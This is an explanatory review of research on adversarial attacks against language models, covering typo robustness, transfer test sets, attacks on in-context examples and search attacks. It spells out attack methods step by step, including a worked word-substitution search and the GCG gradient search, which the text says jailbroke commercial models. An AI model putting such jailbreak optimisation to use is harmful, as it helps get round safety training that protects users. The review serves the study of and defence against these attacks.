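1. Run the training texts through the model and keep the ones that it labels correctly. For each of these, record the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the position where it predicts the label. Do this separately for each layer.
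2. In each layer, find the main directions in which the recorded states differ from one another, using a standard method called principal component analysis. Together these directions form a flat surface in a high-dimensional space, and most of the correct states lie close to it.
3. When new texts arrive, add a second prefix to the trained one. Adjust it in 5 or 10 small steps so that the new texts' states move closer to the surface, then let the model predict the labels.

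The quantity that the third step makes as small as possible is

distance = sum over layers j of ‖H_j × (I − Q_j)‖

Here H_j holds the states of the new texts in layer j. The matrix Q_j projects a state onto the surface, and I is the identity matrix, so multiplying by I − Q_j leaves only the part of the state that lies off the surface. Yang and Liu applied this to the bottom three of GPT-2-medium's 24 layers, which worked better than applying it to the top ones. The method doesn't require the new texts' correct labels or knowledge of which attack, if any, someone has used on them.

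These were the accuracies on SST-2:

| Attack | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.48% | 92.59% |
| Synonyms (PWWS) | 16.64% | 50.36% |
| Lookalike characters (VIPER) | 1.92% | 44.65% |
| Paraphrases (SCPN) | 31.58% | 58.54% |
| Misspellings and replaced words (TextBugger) | 8.84% | 46.68% |
| Three words in front (universal triggers) | 5.05% | 85.72% |

The defence restored 92% of the accuracy lost to universal triggers, but only 44% to 47% of the accuracy lost to the other four attacks. Against those four, the defended model did about as well as guessing. On the news items, the defence had almost no effect against lookalike characters, raising accuracy from 24.55% to 24.93%.

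It still did better than adversarial training of the prefix, which took about five times as long as ordinary prefix-tuning and left accuracy on SST-2 between 4.88% and 35.42%. Yang and Liu also tried training on texts that PWWS had altered. After 100 passes through the data, accuracy against PWWS had reached 56.62%, but accuracy against lookalike characters had fallen to 23.01%, from 42.12% after 20 passes.

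All five attacks date from 2018 and 2019, so nobody designed them to get round this defence. An adaptive attacker could look for edits that change the label while keeping the model's state close to the surface. The results in the table are therefore probably the best the defence could do.

Yang and Liu describe GPT-2-medium as a large-scale model, but GPT-3, which OpenAI had released two years earlier, was about 500 times larger. Their experiments provide good evidence about how prefix-tuned classifiers fail, but little evidence about whether more capable models fail in the same way.

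### Test sets made for older models

Searching for a change that causes an error takes many queries, so researchers often reuse texts that others have already altered. The best-known collection of such texts is AdvGLUE, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Adversarial GLUE*. They took texts from five tasks in GLUE, a standard set of language tests, and altered them with 14 attack methods, including typos, synonyms, paraphrases and irrelevant additions such as random web links. They also added some examples that people had written.

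Wang, Xu and colleagues ran the automatic attacks against BERT, a later variant of it called RoBERTa, and a group of RoBERTa models working together. They kept an altered text only if all three misclassified it, and threw out word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled the remaining texts, and a text counted as valid only if at least four gave it the original label.

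Only about 10% of the generated examples met that standard. The rest had changed the meaning of the text or misled people too. The methods that Wang, Xu and colleagues used included TextBugger and SCPN, which Yang and Liu also used, so some of the errors that Yang and Liu counted were probably reasonable answers to texts whose meaning had changed.

The remaining examples still caused many errors. ELECTRA, a model of the same generation that was not used to build AdvGLUE, averaged 93.16 on GLUE and 41.69 on AdvGLUE.

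*Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced another test set, ANLI, in which each item asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People wrote sentences to fool a model, the researchers trained a new model on the results, and people then tried to fool that one. They did this for three rounds of increasing difficulty. ANLI items are hard new questions rather than adversarial examples in the strict sense, because they weren't made by changing existing text.

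Both test sets consist of inputs that caused errors in particular older models, so testing a newer model on them shows whether those attacks transfer. An attacker who searched for the newer model's own weaknesses might find many more errors.

### ChatGPT on the inherited tests

Wang, Hu and colleagues gave both sets to the version of ChatGPT available on February 13, 2023. ChatGPT had no programming interface yet, so they kept the tests small. They used 576 altered texts from AdvGLUE, 1,200 items from ANLI's hardest round, 30 altered sentences for translation into Chinese, and 431 unaltered texts from two unfamiliar sources. They put the total at 2,089, although the sizes they list add up to 2,237. They tested every model zero-shot, meaning that the prompt contained an instruction and the text but no worked examples.

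The following table gives what they call attack success rates, so lower is better. DeBERTa-L is a 435-million-parameter refinement of BERT, BLOOM is an openly available model with 176 billion parameters, and text-davinci-003 is an OpenAI model closely related to ChatGPT. In MNLI and RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in QNLI it judges whether a sentence answers a question.

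| Model | Film reviews (SST-2) | Duplicate questions (QQP) | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| DeBERTa-L | 66.9 | 39.7 | 64.5 | 46.6 | 60.5 | 69.3 |
| BLOOM | 48.7 | 59.0 | 73.6 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| text-davinci-003 | 44.6 | 55.1 | 44.6 | 38.5 | 34.6 | 62.9 |
| ChatGPT | 39.9 | 18.0 | 32.2 | 34.5 | 24.7 | 55.3 |

ChatGPT did better than the nine other models on every test, but it still got roughly a fifth to two fifths of the AdvGLUE examples wrong, and more than half of the ANLI ones. In one case, it judged that a question about the best things in "Hog Kong" was not equivalent to one about the best thing in Hong Kong. Another question, about what kind of water body hides Genghis Khan's grave, had a random social-media username added to the front. ChatGPT answered that a sentence about a river diverted over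 the grave did not contain the answer.

### Errors that the attack may not have caused

Wang, Hu and colleagues define the attack success rate in the usual way, but the scores they report are almost certainly plain error rates on the altered texts. ChatGPT's 39.9% on film reviews matches 59 errors in 148 texts, and its scores on the other five tests also match a whole number of errors divided by the full number of items. The usual definition could not apply to ANLI, which has no unaltered versions of its items.

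This matters because ChatGPT would have got some of the texts wrong without any alteration. Suppose it would have mislabelled 10 of the 148 original film reviews, and also mislabelled the altered versions of those 10. The attack would then have turned 49 of 138 correct answers into errors, a success rate of about 36%. If it would have mislabelled 30 originals and their altered versions, the success rate would be about 25%. Wang, Hu and colleagues report no scores for the original texts, so we cannot tell how many errors the perturbations caused. The row for guessing shows the same problem, because guessing scores 50% even though perturbations cannot affect it.

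Some of the other scores may also be unrelated to the perturbations. BLOOM and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J had identical error rates on all six tests, most likely because both models gave the same answer to every item in a test, regardless of the text.

The comparison with DeBERTa-L has problems too. DeBERTa-L did worse than guessing on film reviews, which makes sense because it is closely related to the models that AdvGLUE's attacks had to fool. The version that Wang, Hu and colleagues used had also been fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, not to recognise sentiment. They acknowledge that ChatGPT may have seen the original GLUE texts in training. Its 27-point advantage over DeBERTa-L therefore reflects at least these three factors as well as greater robustness.

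Wang, Hu and colleagues also tested the models on two sets of unfamiliar texts, using the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive findings that are right with the share of true cases it finds. On product reviews from the Indian shopping site Flipkart, ChatGPT and DeBERTa-L both scored 60.6, the highest of any model, although DeBERTa-L had done worst on the attacked film reviews. This would be surprising if better out-of-distribution generalisation reliably made models more robust to attacks, but AdvGLUE's bias against BERT's relatives may account for much of the contrast. On the other set, a medical test with 50 possible diagnoses, ChatGPT scored 20.2, compared with 4.0 for guessing.

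### Attacks on ChatGPT itself

For *In ChatGPT We Trust?*, a broad study of how reliably ChatGPT answers questions, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied attacks on characters, words and sentences directly to its inputs instead of reusing old examples. According to Mozes and colleagues, the success rates were high. Shen and colleagues found that changing a single character sometimes affected an answer.

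This is the strongest evidence from the period against the idea that capable models are immune. The attacks targeted ChatGPT, then one of the best models available to the public, rather than BERT. The one-character changes also avoid much of the dispute over whether an attack has altered the meaning. But Shen and colleagues qualify the one-character result with "in certain cases", so it shows that such errors exist, not that they are common.

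### Attacking the worked examples

With in-context learning, attackers can also target the worked examples in the prompt. A prompt might contain eight short articles, each labelled with its topic, followed by a ninth for the model to label. In *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), Wang, Liu and colleagues asked whether an attacker could make the model mislabel the ninth article by editing only the first eight.

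Their attack changes only the text of the examples, leaving the instruction, the labels and the final article untouched. It ranks the words in the examples by how much they matter to the model's answer. For each important word in turn, it tries inserting a character, deleting one, swapping two, or replacing the whole word. It keeps the edit that most reduces the probability of the correct answer, as long as the example stays similar enough to the original by an automatic measure. The search stops when the model's answer changes or the attack reaches its limit. The attack needs the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers, which an ordinary chat window does not show, but it does not need the model's weights.

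One prompt ended with an article about an English footballer. LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, gave the correct label, "athlete", a probability of 89%. The attack made small edits to the examples before that article, such as changing "River" to "Rievr" in an article about a Romanian river. The model then chose "artist", although the article about the footballer had not changed.

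These are LLaMA-7B's results for sorting articles from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, into 14 categories:

| Number of examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 28.8% | 59.39% |
| 4 | 78.4% | 6.8% | 91.33% |
| 8 | 77.8% | 1.8% | 97.72% |

Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that more examples make a model less robust, but more examples also give the attacker more text to edit. The similarity limit applies to each example separately, so a prompt with eight examples allows roughly eight times as many changes as a prompt with one. The model might therefore fail more often even if it is no more sensitive to any single typo. A fairer test would keep the total number of edits constant as the number of examples grows.

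A higher attack success rate does not always mean that a model is less robust. On film reviews, LLaMA-7B's accuracy under attack was almost the same with one example (40.0%) as with eight (40.2%). The success rate still rose from 41.90% to 56.42%, because clean accuracy had improved from 69.0% to 92.2%, which gave the attack more correct answers to overturn.

In other tests, the model could barely do the task. With eight examples, the attack succeeded every time on RTE, where LLaMA-7B's clean accuracy was only 61.8% and guessing scores about 50%. When a model has so little confidence in its correct answers, small changes can easily make it answer wrongly. Weak performance on the original tasks is a recurring problem with the study, which tested only LLaMA-7B, GPT2-XL and Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA trained on conversations with chatbots. GPT2-XL's clean accuracy on a question-classification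 test never exceeded 31.4%.

Most of the edited examples looked natural. Annotators inspected 100 successful attacks on LLaMA-7B for each setting and rated 88% to 96% of them coherent, grammatical and fluent.

An attacker may not know what question the user will ask. Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore built a second version to find edits that work on many inputs. It picks 15 inputs at random, attacks them one after another, and keeps a new set of edits only if it lowers accuracy across all 15. With eight DBpedia examples, this reduced LLaMA-7B's average accuracy on inputs not used in the search from 78.55% to 21.74%. Edits made for a single input reduced it only to 52.66%. On RTE, the second version lowered accuracy on new inputs only slightly, from 63.89% to 57.72%.

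This would matter to a company that puts the same stored examples in front of every customer's request, because someone who tampered with the examples once could cause errors for all of its customers. But a person who can edit the examples can often change the labels or instructions too, which would be easier. The main advantage of typos is that someone checking the file might overlook them or take them for honest mistakes.

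### Comparing successive versions

In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) tested whether each new version of a model does better on old attacks, as we would expect if robustness came automatically with better models. They first posted the study in August 2023 and have since extended it to models as recent as Alibaba's Qwen3, so many of its results describe later models.

They used altered questions from AdvGLUE and altered instructions from a collection called PromptBench. An altered instruction might have a few random characters at the end. Both collections came from attacks on smaller surrogate models, so this again tested transfer. They measured the damage with the same formula as the attack success rate.

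The models did not improve consistently from one version to the next. Of three versions of GPT-3.5, the middle one, from November 2023, did worst. With clean inputs and no worked examples, it scored 0.189 on film reviews, while the other two scored 0.874 and 0.742. With altered instructions, it scored 0.038, while the others scored 0.556 and 0.430.

A score of 0.189 is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which suggests that misreading was not the main problem. Liu and colleagues inspected the outputs and found that this version often ignored the required answer format. An application that depends on that format would still fail, but a model can understand a review and still answer in the wrong format. Scoring was also a problem with Llama, whose tokenizer splits the label "not_entailment" into five tokens.

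The results for GPT-4 look quite different. On MNLI, with worked examples in the prompt, four successive versions scored as follows:

| GPT-4 version | Clean instructions | Altered instructions |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 0.871 | 0.877 |
| November 2023 | 0.837 | 0.827 |
| January 2024 | 0.859 | 0.850 |
| April 2024 | 0.685 | 0.652 |

The altered instructions barely affected GPT-4's accuracy. The June 2023 version did slightly better with them, and even the April 2024 version lost only about 5% of its accuracy. The April 2024 version was much less accurate than the others, but this was also true on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues are right that newer versions were not consistently better, but the old attacks had almost stopped working on GPT-4 in this test. They may have failed because GPT-4 is more robust or because they were made for much weaker models, and a transfer test cannot distinguish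 between these explanations.

Safety training may explain some of the setbacks. The GPT-3.5 version that did worst at classification was also the best of the three at resisting jailbreaks. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on about 20,000 safety examples. Its rate of refusing forbidden requests under one jailbreak method rose from 0.169 to 0.863, while its score on film reviews fell from 0.838 to 0.522. It also got worse at two other classification tasks, but improved on two where it had started close to zero. The experiment shows that resistance to jailbreaks can rise while accuracy on altered text falls, though one test on a small model can't establish what caused the setbacks in OpenAI's models.

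### What this leaves open about the most capable models

Mozes and colleagues were right that attacks still worked on language models in 2023. Shen and colleagues' attacks on ChatGPT refute the claim that a capable model is immune, since a single clear failure is enough to do so. But the experiments of 2022 and 2023 could not show how vulnerable such models are.

The studies that ran a full search and reported clean accuracy used GPT-2 or models with 7 billion parameters. Those that covered ChatGPT and its successors mostly relied on examples inherited from attacks on BERT and its relatives. These examples miss any weakness that the older models did not share, so they may make a new model look safer than it is. They can also make it look less safe, because a study that doesn't measure accuracy on the original texts counts mistakes the model would have made anyway as successes of the attack.

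To settle whether small input changes still cause errors in capable models, researchers would need to search for adversarial examples against the strongest model available, measure its accuracy on the same texts before alteration, and have people check that the correct answers had not changed. None of the three studies central to Mozes and colleagues' discussion of text attacks tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had released five months before their review. Researchers have since run searches against newer models.

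## Tests with typing errors and other undirected changes

*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, reports that every large language model researchers had tested by then lost accuracy on misspelled text. Undirected changes like these should be the easiest kind for a capable model to handle, because nobody chooses them to cause errors and the web text that models learn from is full of ordinary typos. The losses were not always large. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) describes tests in which GPT-4 tolerated misspellings almost as well as people do.

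### Keyboard slips, swapped letters and filler words

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, altered test questions in three ways. A keyboard slip replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, so "explains" became "expkains". A letter swap turned "melted" into "meltde". The third change added a filler, "um" or "you know", and left the other words alone. They altered 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the words, and each slip or swap was at a random place in the word.

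The questions came from four standard tests. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, PIQA asks about everyday physical tasks, HellaSwag asks which continuation of a text is most likely, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems that take several steps. These are the average accuracies over the four tests when one word in ten had a typo:

| Model | No typos | Keyboard slips | Letter swaps |
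|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 47.6% | 45.9% |

With reasoning off, a keyboard slip in every tenth word doubled GPT-5.4's wrong answers, from 37 to 74 out of 400 questions. Letter swaps lowered its accuracy by 5.0 points, much less than the 12.9 to 17.2 points for the four open models. The drop from keyboard slips was 9.3 points, closer to the open models' 11.2 to 14.6. For GPT-4o, keyboard slips lowered accuracy by 8.0 points.

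Fillers barely changed the open models' scores. With fillers at the 30% rate, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.0% on GSM8K, compared with 84.5% on the clean problems. Keyboard slips at the same rate lowered its score to 19.1%. Zhu and colleagues did not test fillers on the GPT models.

Surprisingly, GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy with reasoning on (14.7 points) than with it off (9.3 points). Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage, but they gave the GPT models only 100 questions per test, compared with 1,000 for the open models. A score of 85% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The difference between the two losses is 22 answers out of 400, and HellaSwag alone accounts for 17 of them. On PIQA, reasoning halved the loss, from 16 points to 8. Reasoning did not remove the problem in these tests, but the data are too limited to show that it generally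 makes the problem worse.

### From a typo to a wrong answer

Zhu and colleagues explain the losses in three steps:

1. A typo breaks a familiar word into unusual tokens.
2. The fragments draw attention away from the rest of the question. In each layer of a model, attention weights that add up to 1 set how much each position takes in from the others. When letter swaps hit 10% of the words, damaged tokens received 10% of the attention in Llama-3.1-8B and 31% in Qwen3.5-9B.
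3. The model loses something that it can't recover from the rest of the text, most often a number.

In one GSM8K problem, typing errors increased the number of tokens from 48 to 63. The fragments of the mistyped words received 67% of the attention in four of Llama-3.1-8B's middle layers, and the model answered 4, a number copied from the problem, instead of 14.

The third step has the best support. In 237 cases where a model had solved the clean GSM8K problem, the answer became wrong 77% of the time if a swap affected a number and 33% if it did not. Once the researchers accounted for this, neither the share of damaged tokens nor the amount of diverted attention helped predict errors. In maths problems that contained an irrelevant sentence, letter swaps in the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while swaps in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5.

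However, some of the GSM8K errors are not the model's fault. If a swap turns 48 apples into 84, the correct answer changes, and a model that solves the altered problem is still marked wrong. The 33% figure is therefore the fairer measure of the model's weakness. Damaged numbers are also a problem for the explanation. Zhu and colleagues point out that they usually remain ordinary numbers and are too short to break into fragments. The first step of the explanation therefore doesn't seem to apply to the most harmful typos.

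### Longer text or broken tokens

Typos usually make a text longer in tokens, and the extra length might itself be what hurts. To check, Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B several versions of the same 500 GSM8K problems, including one with enough neutral extra words to match the length of the versions with typos:

| Version | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 59 | 69.4% |
| Fillers | 63 | 68.6% |
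| Neutral extra words | 62 | 66.2% |
| Keyboard slips | 62 | 64.2% |
| Letter swaps | 62 | 68.2% |

Keyboard slips caused 10 more errors than neutral words, as the explanation predicts. But letter swaps caused 10 fewer than neutral words, although they broke up just as many tokens as keyboard slips did. In the main experiment, letter swaps at the same rate reduced the same model's GSM8K score from 69.8% to 42.0%. The discrepancy between the two letter-swap results is many times larger than the effect the control was supposed to isolate, so the control provides little evidence for or against the explanation.

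Zhu and colleagues instead statistically analyzed 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the clean question correctly. Errors were more common when the text was more fragmented, and this link became stronger when they controlled for the number of added tokens. But the analysis combines all four typo rates. A text with more typos is more fragmented and has also lost more information, so fragmentation may partly reflect how damaged the text is.

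Researchers can change how a text is split into tokens without changing its spelling. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave models correctly spelled text split at random into smaller tokens, such as "c" and "at" for "cat". On average across 20 tests, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. Even when every character was its own token, Qwen kept 90.8%.

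Splitting words this way throughout the problem lowered Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score by 11.7 points. In the main experiment by Zhu and colleagues, swapping letters in only a tenth of the words lowered the same model's score by 27.8 points. The two studies used different prompts and samples, but the comparison suggests that misspelling does more harm than splitting. Kaplan and colleagues' work on how Llama 2 reassembles words also suggested this.

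Another control by Zhu and colleagues supports this reading. They imitated the errors of scanning software, which confuses characters that look alike. These errors broke up more tokens than letter swaps did, but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's GSM8K score only from 95% to 91%, while letter swaps lowered it to 79%. The researchers suggest that fragments do harm only when the model has rarely seen them.

### Restoring attention and content

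If typos do their damage by diverting attention, pointing the attention back at the right places should help. Zhu and colleagues tested this by running a model on the clean and damaged versions of the same problem. They matched up the positions in the two texts and then transferred parts of the clean run into the damaged one. They did this with the attention scores, with the vectors that represent the tokens (the content), and with both together. They measured the benefit as

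recovery = (accuracy after the transfer − accuracy with typos) ÷ (clean accuracy − accuracy with typos)

A recovery of 100% means that the transfer undid all the damage, and a negative one means that it made things worse. Each model solved 100 GSM8K problems with letter swaps in 10% of the words:

| Model | Loss to swaps | Attention restored | Content restored | Both restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
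| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 points | −41% | 56% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 24 points | −25% | 25% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 points | −59% | −27% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 points | −164% | 21% | −50% |

Restoring attention alone made every model worse, although for Mistral the change was within the margin of error. This is probably because the models then attended to the right places, but the words there were still damaged. Restoring the content alone clearly helped only Llama. Restoring both helped three of the four models. Qwen still did worse, but its percentages are very uncertain because it had lost so little to begin with.

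The experiment is good evidence that diverted attention can't be fixed as a separate fault. In a related test, reducing attention to unusual tokens lowered GSM8K accuracy by up to 31 points, presumably because models use these tokens to work out the intended word.

### Why spell-checking did not reliably help

The obvious remedy is to correct the text before the model reads it. Zhu and colleagues tried three remedies with Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions each from BoolQ and GSM8K. They report the results as recovery percentages, which correspond to these changes in the number of correct answers:

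| Remedy | BoolQ, slips | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, slips | GSM8K, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Prompt that allows for typos | −15 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
| Model corrects the text first | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |

The spell-checker's effects were small enough that chance could explain all four results. It sometimes replaced a word containing swapped letters with a real but wrong word, which hid the mistake. When the model corrected the text itself, it rewrote parts of the BoolQ passages that the questions depended on, and its score fell from 73% to 13%. Using the much larger Llama-3.3-70B as the corrector reversed the drop caused by keyboard slips on BoolQ but did not improve scores in the other three conditions.

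The researchers also built a defence that flags suspicious words and replaces each with a similar dictionary word. It found most of the damaged words, but restored the correct word only 67% to 70% of the time. In eight tests across four models, it never improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

No corrector can fix a typo that looks like correct text, such as "84 apples" where the writer meant 48. The case against spell-checking is weaker for ordinary words, because the strongest corrector Zhu and colleagues tried was Llama-3.3-70B, and a better one might do more.

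### Why the results differ

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial and open models on six multiple-choice tests, giving each word outside equations a 50% chance of getting a typo. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell 4.3 points, from 78.6% to 74.4%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 9.3 points, and open Qwen and Llama models lost between 7.1 and 9.3. An AI judge, which agreed with human experts 94% of the time, found that 99.8% of 2,400 altered questions still had the information needed to answer them.

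These losses are far smaller than those Zhu and colleagues found at lower typo rates. Qwen3-8B lost 8.5 points in Romanou and colleagues' tests, whereas the similarly sized Qwen3.5-9B lost 47 points in Zhu and colleagues' tests when 30% of words had keyboard slips. The two studies used different questions and different typo-making software, and Romanou and colleagues let models reason in writing before they answered. *perturber* (2026), which presents a shared library of text changes, notes that researchers now write their own code for these changes in each study, so results from different studies are not directly comparable.

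Losses also don't grow in proportion to the number of typos. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), GPT-4o mini's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 82.1% to 74.9% when 5% of the words had a typo. That was more than half of the drop with typos in 75% of the words, when it scored 68.8%.

The task matters at least as much, and the main reason seems to be that some inputs contain more redundancy than others. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested a small model with heavy typos, at a rate of 20%. The typos changed 28% of its decisions about whether one sentence follows from another, but at most 3% of its decisions about how urgently patients need care. Descriptions of patients contain several clues that point to the same decision, so losing one matters little. A maths problem usually gives each number only once, so a typo in a number is more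 likely to cause an error.

Writing code is a special case. When Romanou and colleagues altered words and spacing in programming tasks, Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 47.6% to 1.8%. The model had often understood the task but copied the broken words into its program, which then would not run. Zheng and colleagues found that models without instruction training similarly imitate apparent misspellings in oddly split text and drift into nonsense. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-5, GPT-5-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 also lost accuracy on programming tasks under most kinds of altered wording.

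Similar models can also differ widely in how much typos affect them. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well open models recognise what a user is asking for. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean requests, but typos hurt it almost nine times as much as they hurt its successor, Qwen2.5-7B. Writing everything in lower case had no effect on any of the 28 models that could do the task reasonably well.

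Typos have little effect on some systems. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a decision model called Jev 1.13 lost only 0.7 to 2.2 points on average when typos and other noise affected 10% to 20% of the words. However, a confidence threshold that met a 95% target on clean text missed it on noisy text. A company that uses such a threshold to decide which answers need a human check would let through more errors than it expected.

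Real typos may also be milder than random ones. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues, who found small losses, took most of their typos from a collection of more than 40,000 that Wikipedia editors had corrected. Many real misspellings are common, unlike "expkains". The collection contained few misspelled names, so the researchers had to create typos in other ways for a test on recognising names.

These studies covered OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's up to Claude Opus 4.5. None tested GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, so it is still unknown how well the strongest current models handle typos.

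### Misspelled medical questions

*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested how typos affect a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a medical relative of BERT, on tasks such as identifying the disease category of a medical abstract. Earlier research cited in the paper found typos in about 14% of health-related searches. Across 24 combinations of model, task and typo rate, performance improved with typos in 4, fell by less than 5% in 11, and fell by 5% to 50% in 9. Deleting words was worse, cutting performance by more than half in 4 of 24 combinations.

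A model can give more correct answers after typos are added without understanding the text better. One dataset labelled an abstract about gallbladder cancer as digestive disease. The model classified it under tumours, which was a reasonable answer. When typos changed words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model gave the dataset's answer.

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and three other models messages from patients and asked whether each patient should manage at home, visit a clinic or get a resource such as a lab test. They altered the messages in nine ways, including typos, extra spaces and dramatic language. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported that all nine changes made models 7% to 9% more likely to suggest managing at home.

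The paper's own figures for typos are less alarming. Typos increased changes in the advice about managing at home by 7.0%, but these changes could be towards more care or less. The shift towards less care was 1.0% for managing at home, well within the margin of error, and 1.9% for clinic visits, which was small but statistically significant. Dramatic language had a larger effect, increasing changes in the advice about managing at home by 12.9%.

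Both medical studies found that typos alter some answers. Joshi and colleagues measured overall performance, which can stay the same if some answers become correct while others become wrong. Gourabathina and colleagues counted the changed answers, which matter to a patient whose advice depends on how well they type. MIT News describes follow-up work in which the same alterations did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians.

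Misleading content seems to cause more errors than informal wording. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) found that rewriting health questions in everyday language lowered models' accuracy by only 1.4 points, while adding false health claims lowered it by 7.2.

### Random typos and the worst typo

All these tests measure average-case robustness. Zhu and colleagues describe the losses they report as the average effect of ordinary typing errors, not the worst case. A model can't do better against the worst typos than it does on average against random ones. Apart from sampling error, GPT-5.4's 81.5% accuracy under random keyboard slips is therefore an upper limit on its accuracy when someone chooses the slips to make it fail.

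The true figure could be far lower, because a random test tries at most a handful of the possible combinations of typing errors. A question of 40 five-letter words can have one typing error in each of four words in more than 57 million ways, counting only where the errors fall.

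## Attacks that search for a damaging change to the text

A search attack on a small classifier may need only about fifteen queries per text to find a change that causes an error. There is far less evidence on stronger models, and much of it depends on whether the altered text still means the same thing.

### How a search finds the damaging words

Suppose a classifier gives the review "A slow start but a moving and funny film" a 92% probability of being positive. An attacker who can see that probability, but nothing inside the model, might proceed like this (the figures are invented):

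1. Remove each word in turn and see how the probability changes. Without "moving" it falls to 71%, and without "funny" to 78%. The other words hardly matter.
2. List replacements for "moving" that keep roughly the same meaning, such as "touching", "stirring" and "affecting".
3. Try each one. "Touching" gives 90%, "stirring" 85% and "affecting" 64%, so keep "affecting".
4. Go on to the next word. Replacing "funny" with "amusing" gives 58%, and with "comical" 46%. The classifier now labels the review negative.

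The first step relies on a simple measure, which Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, give for TextFooler, the attack introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*:

importance of a word = confidence in the correct label with the word − confidence without it

This search took 15 queries: one for the original review, nine to rank its words and five to test replacements. If each of the nine words had three possible replacements, trying every combination would mean testing 4^9, or 262,144, versions of the review. But because the search keeps the best single change at each step, it can miss two changes that do damage only in combination.

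### Searching with gradients

An attacker who has the weights can use gradients, as *HotFlip* did with letters, instead of removing words one by one. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built on that idea to make greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which became a standard attack on language models. GCG adds some tokens to a text and then improves them by repeating three steps:

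1. At every position it may change, use the gradient to estimate how each token in the vocabulary would affect the loss, and shortlist the most promising.
2. Pick a batch of replacements at random from the shortlists and run the model on each.
3. Keep the single replacement that gives the lowest loss.

The loss measures how far the model is from giving the answer that the attacker wants:

loss = −log(probability of the wanted answer)

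For a positive film review, the attacker would want the model to answer "negative". Raising the probability of that answer from 1% to 50% lowers the loss from 4.6 to 0.7.

The second step is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change. The gradient estimates are accurate enough to make a shortlist but not to choose the final swap. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are a million possible swaps, and the shortlists reduce these to a manageable number of trial runs per round.

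The main difference between GCG and an earlier method, AutoPrompt, is that GCG considers all positions in each round, while AutoPrompt chooses one in advance. This raised the success rate from 25% to 88% in a test of making the chatbot Vicuna produce an exact string.

Zou and colleagues used GCG for jailbreaks, optimising the added tokens on three small open models and then trying them on commercial ones. The attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. They suggest that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna, which they used in the optimisation, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. These 2023 figures concern refusals, so they don't show how often a model misreads a text. But the same search works for any answer the attacker wants, including a wrong label or number.

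### Evolved and learned attacks on small classifiers

Two studies from 2026 try to improve on the greedy search without access to the weights.

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm called GAversary, which needs only the classifier's output scores. It starts with a population of altered versions of a text, each with up to five words replaced. In each generation, it favours the versions that come closest to fooling the classifier, randomly mixes the replacements from two parent versions, and adds another replacement. Because it changes several words at once, it can find combinations that a greedy search would miss.

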